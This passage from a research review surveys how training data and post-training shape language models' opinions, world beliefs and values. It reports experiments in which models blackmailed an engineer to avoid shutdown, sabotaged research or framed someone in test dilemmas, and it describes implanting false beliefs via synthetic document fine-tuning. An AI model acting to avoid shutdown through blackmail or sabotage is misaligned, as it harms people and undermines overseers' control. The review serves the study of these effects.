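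There seem to be no measured results on women's roles, empire or science. Göttlich and colleagues write that models like Ranke-4B reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than prompted modern models do, but they give no figures.

### No full survey, and no debate

No published study appears to have given one of these models a full values survey. Yakura and colleagues came closest. They took twelve questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and turned them into unfinished sentences. A question from 1936 became a sentence about a wife who takes a job although her husband earns enough for both, with one blank for the verdict and another, after "because", for the reason. They sampled Talkie's completions many times, but only to choose one answer per question for the participants to guess. They preferred the most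 frequent position, and required the answer to be short, coherent and possible to guess. The chosen answers are therefore some evidence of Talkie's usual views on twelve questions, but little evidence of how stable those views are.

A proper survey would not be hard to run. Levine and colleagues have already trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, using the same architecture and amount of computation but text from the modern web. They compared the two models on language, arithmetic and general knowledge. Asking both base models the same moral questions would give a fairly direct estimate of how the corpus affects a model's opinions. Ranke-4B's several training cutoffs would allow a similar comparison between, say, 1913 and 1946.

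No study seems to have tested whether argument can move such a model from a period view. Participants in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues tried to do this by challenging Talkie's reasoning and pointing out that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups unequally. But the researchers were studying the participants and did not measure whether Talkie changed its answers.

This is a pity, because a model trained on an old corpus could help separate the effect of argument from that of frequency. Talkie's training data almost certainly includes John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869) and may include Henry Salt's *Animals' Rights* (1892), which argues against eating meat. Both books defended unpopular positions well, but they were outnumbered by ordinary text that took the opposite for granted. If Talkie still expresses the majority view, then exposure to a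 good argument in pretraining was not enough. Someone could then present Mill's argument in conversation and see whether Talkie changes its answer. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because Yakura and colleagues found Talkie too weak to stay coherent over long conversations.

### Adding novels, partisan news and propaganda

Other researchers have trained an existing model further on selected text instead of changing its original corpus. An early example is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), in which Feng and colleagues continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and Reddit posts. They then measured how much the models agreed with statements from a political quiz. The models generally moved towards the politics of the added text, but most of the shifts were small. Neither model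 was an assistant, so the experiment could not show whether the shifts would survive post-training.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) trained language models on BookPAGE, their corpus of 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. For each of the seven decades, they trained one copy each of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Gemini 1.0 Pro on that decade's novels. They report more than 7,772 passages of about 8,000 tokens for each decade, or 62 million tokens. That would be nearly a million tokens for each of the 64 novels from the 1950s, so the total is probably for the whole corpus.

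They then had each copy complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", fifty times per sentence. These are some of the results for Llama:

| What the completion described | 1950s novels | 1980s novels | 2010s novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman as chief executive | 8% | 4% | 22% |
| A woman's partner in a same-sex engagement | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| A Black mathematician | 28% | 22% | 6% |
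| A Muslim defacing a monument | 22% | 36% | 48% |

Each percentage comes from fifty completions, so 8% and 22% represent four and eleven answers, a difference that chance could nearly explain. The change for the monument is larger but not steady. Madhusudan and colleagues link the rise in the 2000s, from 26% to 38%, to the attacks of September 2001, yet the figure had already been 34% for the 1960s and 36% for the 1980s. The general finding that the novels changed the completions is better supported than any explanation of a particular decade.

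Novels may show women running companies, but they seldom argue that women can, so a shift of this kind would be an effect of exposure without argument. It need not conflict with Brazilek and Dunn's finding that text describing a scene does not transmit a position, because the two studies measured different things. Madhusudan and colleagues recorded whom a model puts in a role, and a model could put more women in executive roles without changing its position on whether women should lead. All three models had been through post-training before they were trained on the novels, so this experiment doesn't show whether such effects would survive post-training either.

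Waight and colleagues (2026) found large amounts of material from China's state-directed media in open Chinese-language training data. When they trained an open model further on such material, it answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably. They also found that commercial assistants were more favourable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese than in English. Those assistants had been through post-training, so the influence may well survive it. But Chinese text differs from English text in many ways besides propaganda, and those differences could also explain the gap between languages.

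### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on corpora that differed in how much text they contained about AI systems behaving well or badly. They then tested the models in situations where an AI could act either as its developers would want or against their wishes. Extra documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving ones raised it. Post-training made these differences smaller but did not remove them.

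This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Talkie and a modern model, since most of the text stayed the same and the researchers controlled what they added. However, the result may not carry over to views on meat or migration. Documents about AI systems may influence how an assistant behaves because they can describe the character it is supposed to play, which a document about pig farming doesn't do.

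### Facts and arguments change along with opinions

All these experiments show that the text caused the change, which the correlations between corpora and opinions could not show. But the experiments don't show that the models changed by absorbing opinions, because a new corpus also brings new facts and arguments. Underwood and colleagues mention that books of the 1910s often explained beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1, as a fungal infection. A model trained only on those books would recommend the wrong treatment even if its reasoning were sound.

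Moral views can depend on facts in the same way. Talkie's objection to interracial marriage rests on a claim about how such marriages turn out. Someone who believed that claim, and had never seen good evidence against it, could reach Talkie's conclusion by an ordinary inference. Talkie's answer doesn't show whether it made that inference or picked up the conclusion first and supplied a reason because the sentence it had to complete contained the word "because".

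A model trained on the novels may also have learned facts about the world rather than new attitudes. More women ran companies in the 2010s than in the 1950s, and a model trained on recent fiction may describe more female executives for that reason alone. Similarly, state media report real achievements and leave out failures, so even a fair-minded reader who saw nothing else would come to think well of the government.

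To vary one thing at a time, Yakura and colleagues suggest taking a model trained on text up to 1930 and continuing its training to 1950 twice, once with text about the Second World War and once without. But nearly everything written in those years refers to the war, so someone would have to write the second corpus specially. Separating the effect of reasons from that of opinions would also require specially written text, because no archive contains two bodies of text with the same facts and conclusions, only one of which argues for those conclusions.

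## How much of a model's outlook is set after pretraining?

Pretraining text can make a model lean toward certain views, but the assistants people talk to have also been through post-training, in which developers try to make the model helpful, polite and hard to misuse. Few developers set out to teach it whether the world is safe or whether ghosts exist.

Training after pretraining could shift a model's views even when no one intends it to. An example answer about immigration usually takes a position, even if its author only wanted to show what a clear answer looks like. Raters who like a cautious tone may also reward cautious opinions. Training on one subject may also affect how a model treats others. For example, a model trained not to claim feelings for itself may become less willing to attribute them to a cow.

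### Opinions that come with example answers

Example answers can be even more politically lopsided than those used for OLMo 3. Ceron and colleagues classed 1.5% of the examples for an earlier model, OLMo 2, as left-leaning and 0.12% as right-leaning, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The ratio in that model's main pretraining corpus was under 3 to 1.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how examples like these change a model's stances. The researchers trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two public datasets, stopping at intervals to ask 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. The other, Alpaca, consists of tasks and answers written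 by a model, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive.

The models took on the stance of whichever instruction-following dataset they were trained on. Training a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, within the first tenth of the training. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely changed the probability of a neutral one. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so one company's caution may have passed into another company's model through the transcripts.

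Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions themselves. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans give different majority answers, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They then built eleven training sets, in which the share of answers from one group ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They scored each trained model as follows:

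agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer and the second group's answer. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic, a model that reproduced the mixture would score 0.7. The models exaggerated the majority, as if 70% had been, say, 85%. Always giving the likeliest answer would exaggerate any majority, but the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities. The shift also appeared, more weakly, on questions that the training had not covered. Letting the models reason before answering brought the scores back close to the mixture.

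By the frequency test, this is a very clear case of absorption. The training data paired questions with answers, and the models gave the more common answer even more often than it appeared in the data. Liu and colleagues also used the trained models as teachers for smaller ones. The smaller models picked up the preferences even when the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions, so a developer could review that material and find nothing objectionable.

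### What raters prefer

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early study now mostly of historical interest, compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The base models came closest to people who were politically moderate, had lower incomes and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, many of them not religious. This fits OpenAI's description of the raters for a related model as mostly young people with college degrees, although OpenAI had not said who rated the models in this study. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs stayed close to the base models.

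On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661, so it was closer to liberals than to very conservative people, but further from both groups than davinci was. Much of the drop seems to have occurred because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas the members of any real group disagree with each other. Its answers on religion were also closer to those of conservatives, which would be odd if training had simply given it its raters' outlook.

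*Value Drifts* suggests that ordinary preference data often contains little information about which opinions to favor. In two popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone and style, and seldom in stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore call the effect of preference training minimal. That seems a little strong, because on climate change two of their three training methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common method raised support for immigration by 0.53.

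Studies of safety behaviour disagree about which stage matters most. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct appeared mainly during preference training. It never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same sequence of stages. The Instruct model's preference data ranked chat answers, while the Think model's ranked the quality of reasoning. For Gemini, training on example answers seems to be enough. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and training on example answers, and the two sets behaved much alike. These models are much larger and newer than those in most such studies, but the tests covered conduct, such as cheating and refusing requests, and not opinions.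 The stage may matter less than whether its data is relevant to the subject.

Pretraining also influences the scores used to train assistants. Developers often get these scores from a reward model, a language model adapted to score answers the way human raters would. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words like "love" and "harmony", while those built on Meta's Llama scored words like "freedom" and "opportunity" higher than the Gemma models did.

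The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. They then trained new reward models from both families on identical preference data. The gap narrowed during training, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. After that many, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others. Some of what looks like the influence of post-training may therefore come indirectly from pretraining.

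### The world before and after post-training

Opinions on immigration are a small part of a worldview. Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied what psychologists call primal world beliefs, which are more general beliefs about whether the world as a whole is good, safe, enticing and alive. The questionnaire has eighteen statements, each scored from 0 to 5. They gave it twenty times to the base model Llama 3.1 70B and ten times to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta made from the same weights. The human range below is one standard deviation either side of the average of 5,171 people.

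| Scale | A high score means the world is | Human average | Human range | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good overall | 3.35 | 2.62 to 4.08 | Within range | Lower, below range |
| Safe | cooperative and not dangerous | 2.88 | 1.97 to 3.79 | Within range | Lower, below range |
| Enticing | abundant and worth exploring | 3.83 | 3.06 to 4.60 | Just below range | No significant change |
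| Alive | animate and full of intention | 3.01 | 1.86 to 4.16 | Within range | Lower, below range |

The Safe, Alive and Good scores fell, while the Enticing score did not. The drop in Good is not a separate finding, because that score uses all the Safe and Enticing statements and two of the Alive ones, so it was likely to fall if Safe and Alive did.

The base model's scores are also hard to interpret. A model that picked answers at random would average 2.5 on every scale, which is within the human range on Safe and Alive, a little below it on Good and clearly below it on Enticing. The base model's results were not very different. Its answers also varied more from one run to the next, which is why it took the questionnaire more often. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) raises the same problem for politics. Assistants often seem further left than their base models, but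 incoherent answers from a base model could hide a lean that was already there.

The base model may have had a fairly cheerful outlook, or it may have had hardly any outlook and scored near the middle. In the second case, post-training would have created a gloomy outlook instead of making a cheerful one gloomier. But noise can't explain the finished model's scores on Safe and Alive, which are well below 2.5.

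Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible. A model that learns to look for possible harm in all sorts of requests might come to describe the world as dangerous, which would explain the drop in its Safe score. It is less clear why safety training would make a model describe the world as more mechanical and less alive. With only one pair of models, the researchers couldn't tell which part of Meta's post-training made the difference. Eight newer assistants also scored below the human average on all four scales, but without their base versions, there is no way to know when the low scores arose.

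### Gods, ghosts and television sets

"Alive" may instead have fallen because developers often discourage assistants from claiming to be conscious. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* that this discouragement affects what models say about other minds, including God's.

Training on one subject can affect answers on another, but not always in the expected way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained on opinions about sports teams. The "coastal" and "southern" models were expected to pick up the politics of their regions. Both changed their answers to many political questions, but in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction. They may simply have learned to voice opinions where they used to decline.

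Kim and colleagues studied three small models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They intervened on the internal activity of the finished models, in one condition to counteract the effect of safety training and in another to strengthen a representation of being conscious. The averages were:

| Measure | Unmodified | Safety training counteracted | Consciousness strengthened | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
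| Belief in God (1 to 6) | 4.58 | 4.81 | 5.01 | – |
| Supernatural belief (0 to 3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 | – |
| Animals have minds (0 to 10) | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Machines have minds (0 to 10) | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

Belief in God rose by only 0.23, less than 5% of the length of the scale, and it did not rise in every model. Gemma 2 2B scored 5.00 in all three conditions. Llama 3 8B rose from 4.13 to 4.66 when the researchers counteracted safety training, but only to 4.41 when they strengthened the representation of consciousness. Only Gemma 2 9B rose at each step. The paper also describes the question inconsistently, with a six-point scale in the main text and four possible answers in the supplement.

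The increase in supernatural belief is a firmer result. Belief rose by 14% of the scale in the first condition and 30% in the second, and it rose at each step in all three models. When asked about life after death, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), the unmodified models averaged −0.73. The average rose to −0.07 in the first condition and 0.53 in the second, compared with 0.61 for the American public.

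The claim in the paper's title, that the interventions restored human beliefs, is less certain. Answers to 95 survey questions on religion, values and feelings did move closer to the public's. But the questions about machines include whether a television set experiences emotions, and people mostly think it doesn't. When the representation of consciousness was strengthened, the models gave animals, chatbots, machines and things like mountains and the wind scores of about 7 out of 10, roughly the same as human beings. The unmodified models had, to some extent, made the distinction that people make between human beings and these other things. On the supernatural questions, belief in vampires, werewolves and the Loch Ness monster all went up.

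A general tendency to say yes could produce much of this pattern. Kim and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing out that the scores for human minds hardly changed, but those scores were already at about 7, where all the others ended up. Accuracy on reasoning tests also stayed the same, which is a better argument because it shows that the models had not just become confused.

The results may not hold for current assistants, which are much larger and have had different safety training. Kim and colleagues mention that when they began, suppressing claims of consciousness also made models worse at working out what people in a story think, but this problem disappeared as new versions came out. The link with religious belief could have disappeared too. The fall on Alive in Llama 3.1 70B is weak evidence that a similar effect occurs in a larger model, but that model is about as old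 as the others tested.

### Different origins or different measures?

Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 took the same side on every policy issue before and after post-training, while Llama 3.1 70B's view of the world seems to have changed a good deal. These findings concern different models, so they are only weak evidence that models get their politics from pretraining and their general outlook from post-training.

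But the two studies measured different things. The policy study used correlations, which would not change if all of OLMo 3's scores dropped equally. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared levels, so they could detect such a drop. They also compared Llama with people who fill in questionnaires, not with its training corpus. People might well describe the world more cheerfully in a questionnaire than in the news reports and comment threads that a model learns from.

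There is some reason to expect post-training to affect a model's outlook more on some topics than others, because safety training deals constantly with danger, and often with what the model is, but rarely with childcare or taxes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared matched base and post-trained models and found that the internal organisation of moral concepts was already present after pretraining. Post-training then altered it in ways that varied between model families.

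How firmly a model holds an answer may matter more than the answer's subject. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OLMo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They called a preference deep if the model mostly gave the same answer when the question came up in everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it didn't. Between the end of pretraining and the end of post-training, deep preferences rose from 9.8% to 12.6% of the questions, and shallow ones from 8.0% to 38.9%. If worldviews behave like this, most of what post-training adds would depend on how someone asks. But a belief that the world is dangerous is very different from a favourite butterfly, and a model may have been trained on far more text relevant to that belief.

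An inexpensive experiment could settle part of this question. The developers of OLMo 3 have released a version of the model from after each stage of training, and Ceron and colleagues have already collected policy opinions from each version. Researchers could give the same versions the eighteen statements about the world and compare how much each kind of view changes, and when. Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose a similar stage-by-stage survey, along with a test of whether preference data about harmlessness lowers the scores.

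Even if a model's outlook comes mostly from post-training, that would not make it more reasoned. In these studies, Liu and colleagues supplied answers, raters supplied preferences, and Kim and colleagues changed the models' internal activity directly. Nobody persuaded a model that the world is unsafe or that God is unlikely to exist. Some of the example answers in WildChat and Alpaca do contain reasons, but imitation training makes a whole answer more likely whether its reasons are good or bad. Developers who deliberately write out the reasons for a principle and train on them are trying something different.

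## Does training on reasons work differently from training on answers?

Models can be trained on arguments, as on any other text. A developer who wanted a model to object to eating meat could train it on short reactions, such as a guest's disgust at a plate of ribs, without stating the opinion behind them. The developer could also generate thousands of invented news reports, menus and school lessons that assume eating meat is wrong, or essays on what pigs feel and why it matters. If training on the essays works differently, the difference should appear in how the model handles cases its training didn't cover.

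### Beliefs taught through reactions

Training a language model on reactions alone can be enough to teach it something that works much like a belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's theory, a belief about oneself shapes many kinds of response, including the thoughts that come to mind, the rules a person lives by, what they notice and remember, and how they explain events and cope. For example, someone who believes he is incapable might see a late bus as another of his failures, and might give up early on a crossword.

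Wu and colleagues chose six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 short first-person reactions to everyday situations, answering questions such as "What went through your mind?" An automatic filter rejected replies that named the belief or explained the speaker's thinking, so the training text hardly ever stated the belief and none of it was meant to argue for it. The researchers then trained ten models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, using a separate copy of each model for each belief.

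They then used 60 questions of five kinds that the training had not covered, such as why an event happened or what the speaker would do next. Each question came with six possible replies, one for each belief. The models didn't write anything. Wu and colleagues counted a model as choosing the reply with the highest score:

score = log *p*(reply | situation) / length of the reply in tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and dividing by length keeps short replies from being chosen just because they are short. Before training, the models chose the reply for any one belief 16.7% of the time on average, or one time in six. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points. The shift appeared in all ten models and on all five kinds of question.

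Several simpler explanations do not account for the shift. Copies trained on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations did not show it. No test reply appeared word for word in the training text, and in a check on one model, even the third of test items least explained by similar wording shifted by 15 points. Training on reactions from which the belief was hard to guess carried over to the new questions in about the same proportion as training on obvious ones. The models had also learned more than a gloomy or cheerful tone. When they chose one of the three replies with the trained tone, they picked the one that matched the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The exception was training on "unlovable", which moved models further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable".

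The training also affected how models answered factual questions, a task that has little to do with feelings. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions and tested three of the smaller models. On questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model answered correctly without this option, the "incapable" version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know". The two versions knew about equally much, and the phrase occurred in only 4 of the 343 reactions written from the belief of being incapable. The "incapable" versions were also more likely to give up after being told an answer was wrong. Describing the belief in a prompt, without training, reproduced most of these effects on behaviour.

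"Belief" may still be too strong a word. For one model, Wu and colleagues subtracted the score that each reply received after the bare prompt "Say something." The shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. Most of the effect was therefore a general tendency to talk in a certain way, whatever the situation. A person's sense of being incapable would presumably show more in an exam than at a bus stop. Wu and colleagues also didn't test whether contrary evidence would weaken the belief, so it is unclear how it would do on the reasons test.

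The result seems to conflict with Brazilek and Dunn's conclusion that text describing a scene does not transmit a position. The difference may partly depend on whose words the model is learning. The shift in one model fell from 22.0 points to 16.5 when Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the thoughts of another person, Sam, and to 11.2 when they presented them as examples on a therapy worksheet. Text that a model learns to produce as its own reply seems to have more effect than text about someone else, although the layout of the examples also differed.

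### Documents that take a claim for granted

Synthetic document fine-tuning is further training on generated documents that all treat some claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues used it to implant 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, 100 degrees too hot. For each claim, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasoning and consequences. From this description, a language model listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and generated ideas for specific documents of each type. It then wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

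A model trained on thousands of documents about hot ovens can repeat the temperature they state. Slocum and colleagues first tested whether it had learned more than that by giving it related problems, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

They also challenged the claim after training. They told the model that its training had included something false and to answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

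Finally, they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. They then checked how it classified the implanted claim.

Training generally succeeded in implanting claims that an ordinary reader might have believed, such as one about a golfer's career decision in 2022 and another that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The models used such claims in related problems and defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade their opponents. They held claims that contradicted basic science or history less consistently. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to check a text. The probes mostly classified implanted claims as true, except for the most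 blatantly false ones. A harder test used probes trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These identified most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

Fit with the model's other knowledge clearly mattered. The higher the probability the original model assigned to the false answer, the better the claim took hold, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.64 on five tests. This might mean that a model checks a new claim against what it has already learned. But a model that only tallied text would show the same pattern, because a pretraining corpus contains far more text against an inverse cube law than against a rumour about a golfer. Such a model would also need more documents to accept the less plausible claims, which is what Slocum and colleagues found.

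Some of their other results also suggest that the models were counting how often a claim appeared more than judging the evidence for it. Documents that cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none had almost the same effect, although a careful reader would care who was making the claim. The researchers also implanted six of the claims in Qwen 3 32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical analysis. The longer reasoning hardly changed its agreement with the claims. In one case it wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

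The debates are harder to interpret because the claims were false. The opposing model therefore had good arguments available, and a model that resisted them did badly on one half of the reasons test. If the claims had been true, the same resistance would have seemed reasonable. By contrast, a model that had only received the claim in its system prompt used it in related problems but often gave it up under pressure.

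These experiments cannot separate the effect of a claim from the effect of the reasons for it, because the documents often contained both. In a training conversation from a variant of the method, for example, the assistant says the hotter oven causes faster rising and better caramelisation. All 24 claims were also about matters of fact, and training on values might work differently.

### Explaining why a value matters

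Anthropic has tried to teach its model Claude values along with the reasons for them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Anthropic uses this 20,000-word document both in training on example answers and in training on rewards, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

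The most direct evidence on explanations comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Earlier Anthropic research found that models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

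The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant did nothing unethical. For another version of the transcripts, they instructed the assistant to oppose deception, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted these instructions before training. The answers in this version tended to discuss the ethics of the situation more. In a further set of examples, users faced the dilemmas instead of the assistant and asked it for advice, and it gave careful answers based on the constitution.

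| Training text | Amount | Unethical choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

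The gap between 15% and 3% does not seem to come from the amount of text, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts. It is less clear whether the presence of reasons explains the gap, because the plain transcripts contained reasoning too. In a published example about boat repairs, the assistant considers sabotaging a rival system but decides against it, reasoning mainly about its assigned goal of vessel safety. In an example from the other set, the assistant describes itself as "explicitly opposed to deception" and bound to work openly. So the experiment compared transcripts with more and less ethical reasoning, and those with more also seem to have contained more statements about the assistant's own values. Given the results of Wu and colleagues, such first-person statements might change behaviour even if the reasoning around them had no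 effect.

The advice examples are a better test of whether training carries over to unfamiliar cases. In them the assistant advises someone who faces a dilemma, whereas in the tests it faces the dilemma itself and can act on it with software tools. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better than the other experimental models on a broader check for bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the tests, had a blackmail rate close to zero. It still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models differ in many other ways.

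Kutasov and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. Claude had drafted each piece of advice and then rewritten it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, unethical choices rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training. The users' dilemmas were the same, so their variety cannot explain the gain. The mere presence of ethical advice cannot explain it either, because the unrevised drafts were also ethical advice, written under an instruction to follow the constitution. The rewriting must have improved something, but it could have been the reasons, the recommendations or both. The researchers hypothesize that the advice teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

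They also fine-tuned on a large set of synthetic documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, and this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the documents' benefit lasted through later training on rewards. This material resembled the tests even less than the advice did, but it mixed explanations with descriptions of Claude's character and examples of good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories are necessary, and that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might work.

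After this training, the models gave somewhat different answers depending on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. They had learned what Claude is supposed to value but did not fully answer as Claude. Something similar could happen with any argument in a training corpus. A model may learn that philosophers object to eating meat, and be able to explain why, without changing its own answers about what to eat.

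OpenAI also wants its models to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in these situations. In October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. It is exploring new training methods to help models learn them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI will share results in future updates, so there are no figures yet to compare with Anthropic's.

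### Reasons, variety and information

A model trained on reasons may handle unfamiliar cases well without using those reasons. Wu and colleagues produced wide effects with a few hundred reactions and no reasons, and rewards may be able to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, though this count doesn't show how large the improvements were. Training on health conversations alone improved its results on subjects outside health. Some of the rewarded answers probably contained reasons, since transparent reasoning was one of the traits. Nobody has compared this method directly with Anthropic's.

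Training on more varied documents can also have wider effects. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of prompts used to generate them, from a single prompt that produced paraphrases of one description to 20,000 distinct prompts. Using more prompts made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related problems. Plain explanatory text about a claim also worked less well than the invented documents, even with the same number of tokens. Explanations of a value tend to bring in consequences, comparisons and exceptions, so they may help partly because they show the value from more sides.

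Explanations also carry more information than bare examples. Suppose a model learns from a transcript in which an assistant declines to sabotage a rival company's software. At least four rules would fit this example: don't harm people to reach a goal, don't touch other companies' systems, don't act without permission, and don't do anything that a log file would record. An explanation that mentions the people who depend on the software makes the model much more likely to learn the first rule, which also covers blackmail. The model would then do better on the blackmail test without needing to judge whether the explanation was any good.

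Training several copies of a model on the same refusals to recommend meat could partly separate these possibilities. One copy would get explanations about animals' pain and another would get explanations about farming emissions, matched in length and variety. If the content of the reasons guides what a model learns, the first copy should object less to oysters, and the second should object more to beef than to chicken. This result would still fit the information account, because an explanation about pain indicates which rule to follow whether or not the argument is sound.

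A third copy could be trained on reasons that don't support the conclusion, for example that pigs are mentioned in many old songs. If bad reasons spread a value to new cases as well as good ones do, then training on reasons is a richer kind of exposure. If good reasons work better, then their quality matters during training. Rewriting the advice had a large effect, which fits the second possibility, but the rewriting may have changed the recommendations along with the reasons, and none of these experiments included deliberately bad arguments for the same conclusions.

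Changing the assistant's name is an easier way to test whether a model has learned to act on reasons. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it was falling back on descriptions of AI systems in its pretraining text, many of which come from science fiction. A reason not to sabotage research applies whatever the assistant is called, so a model that had learned to act on that reason should behave equally well under any name. The researchers don't report whether training on advice or on the constitution reduced the difference between names.

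## How far can conversation and reading move a model's position?

Developers can retrain a model to change its views, but users can only give it text, by arguing with it, pasting in an article or having it search the web. Any of these may change its next answer.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured changes in a model's position by asking for it before and after a task. The model either talked with another model that took the opposite side, or read or researched a political work. The six models they tested all date from 2025.

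### Debate and persuasion

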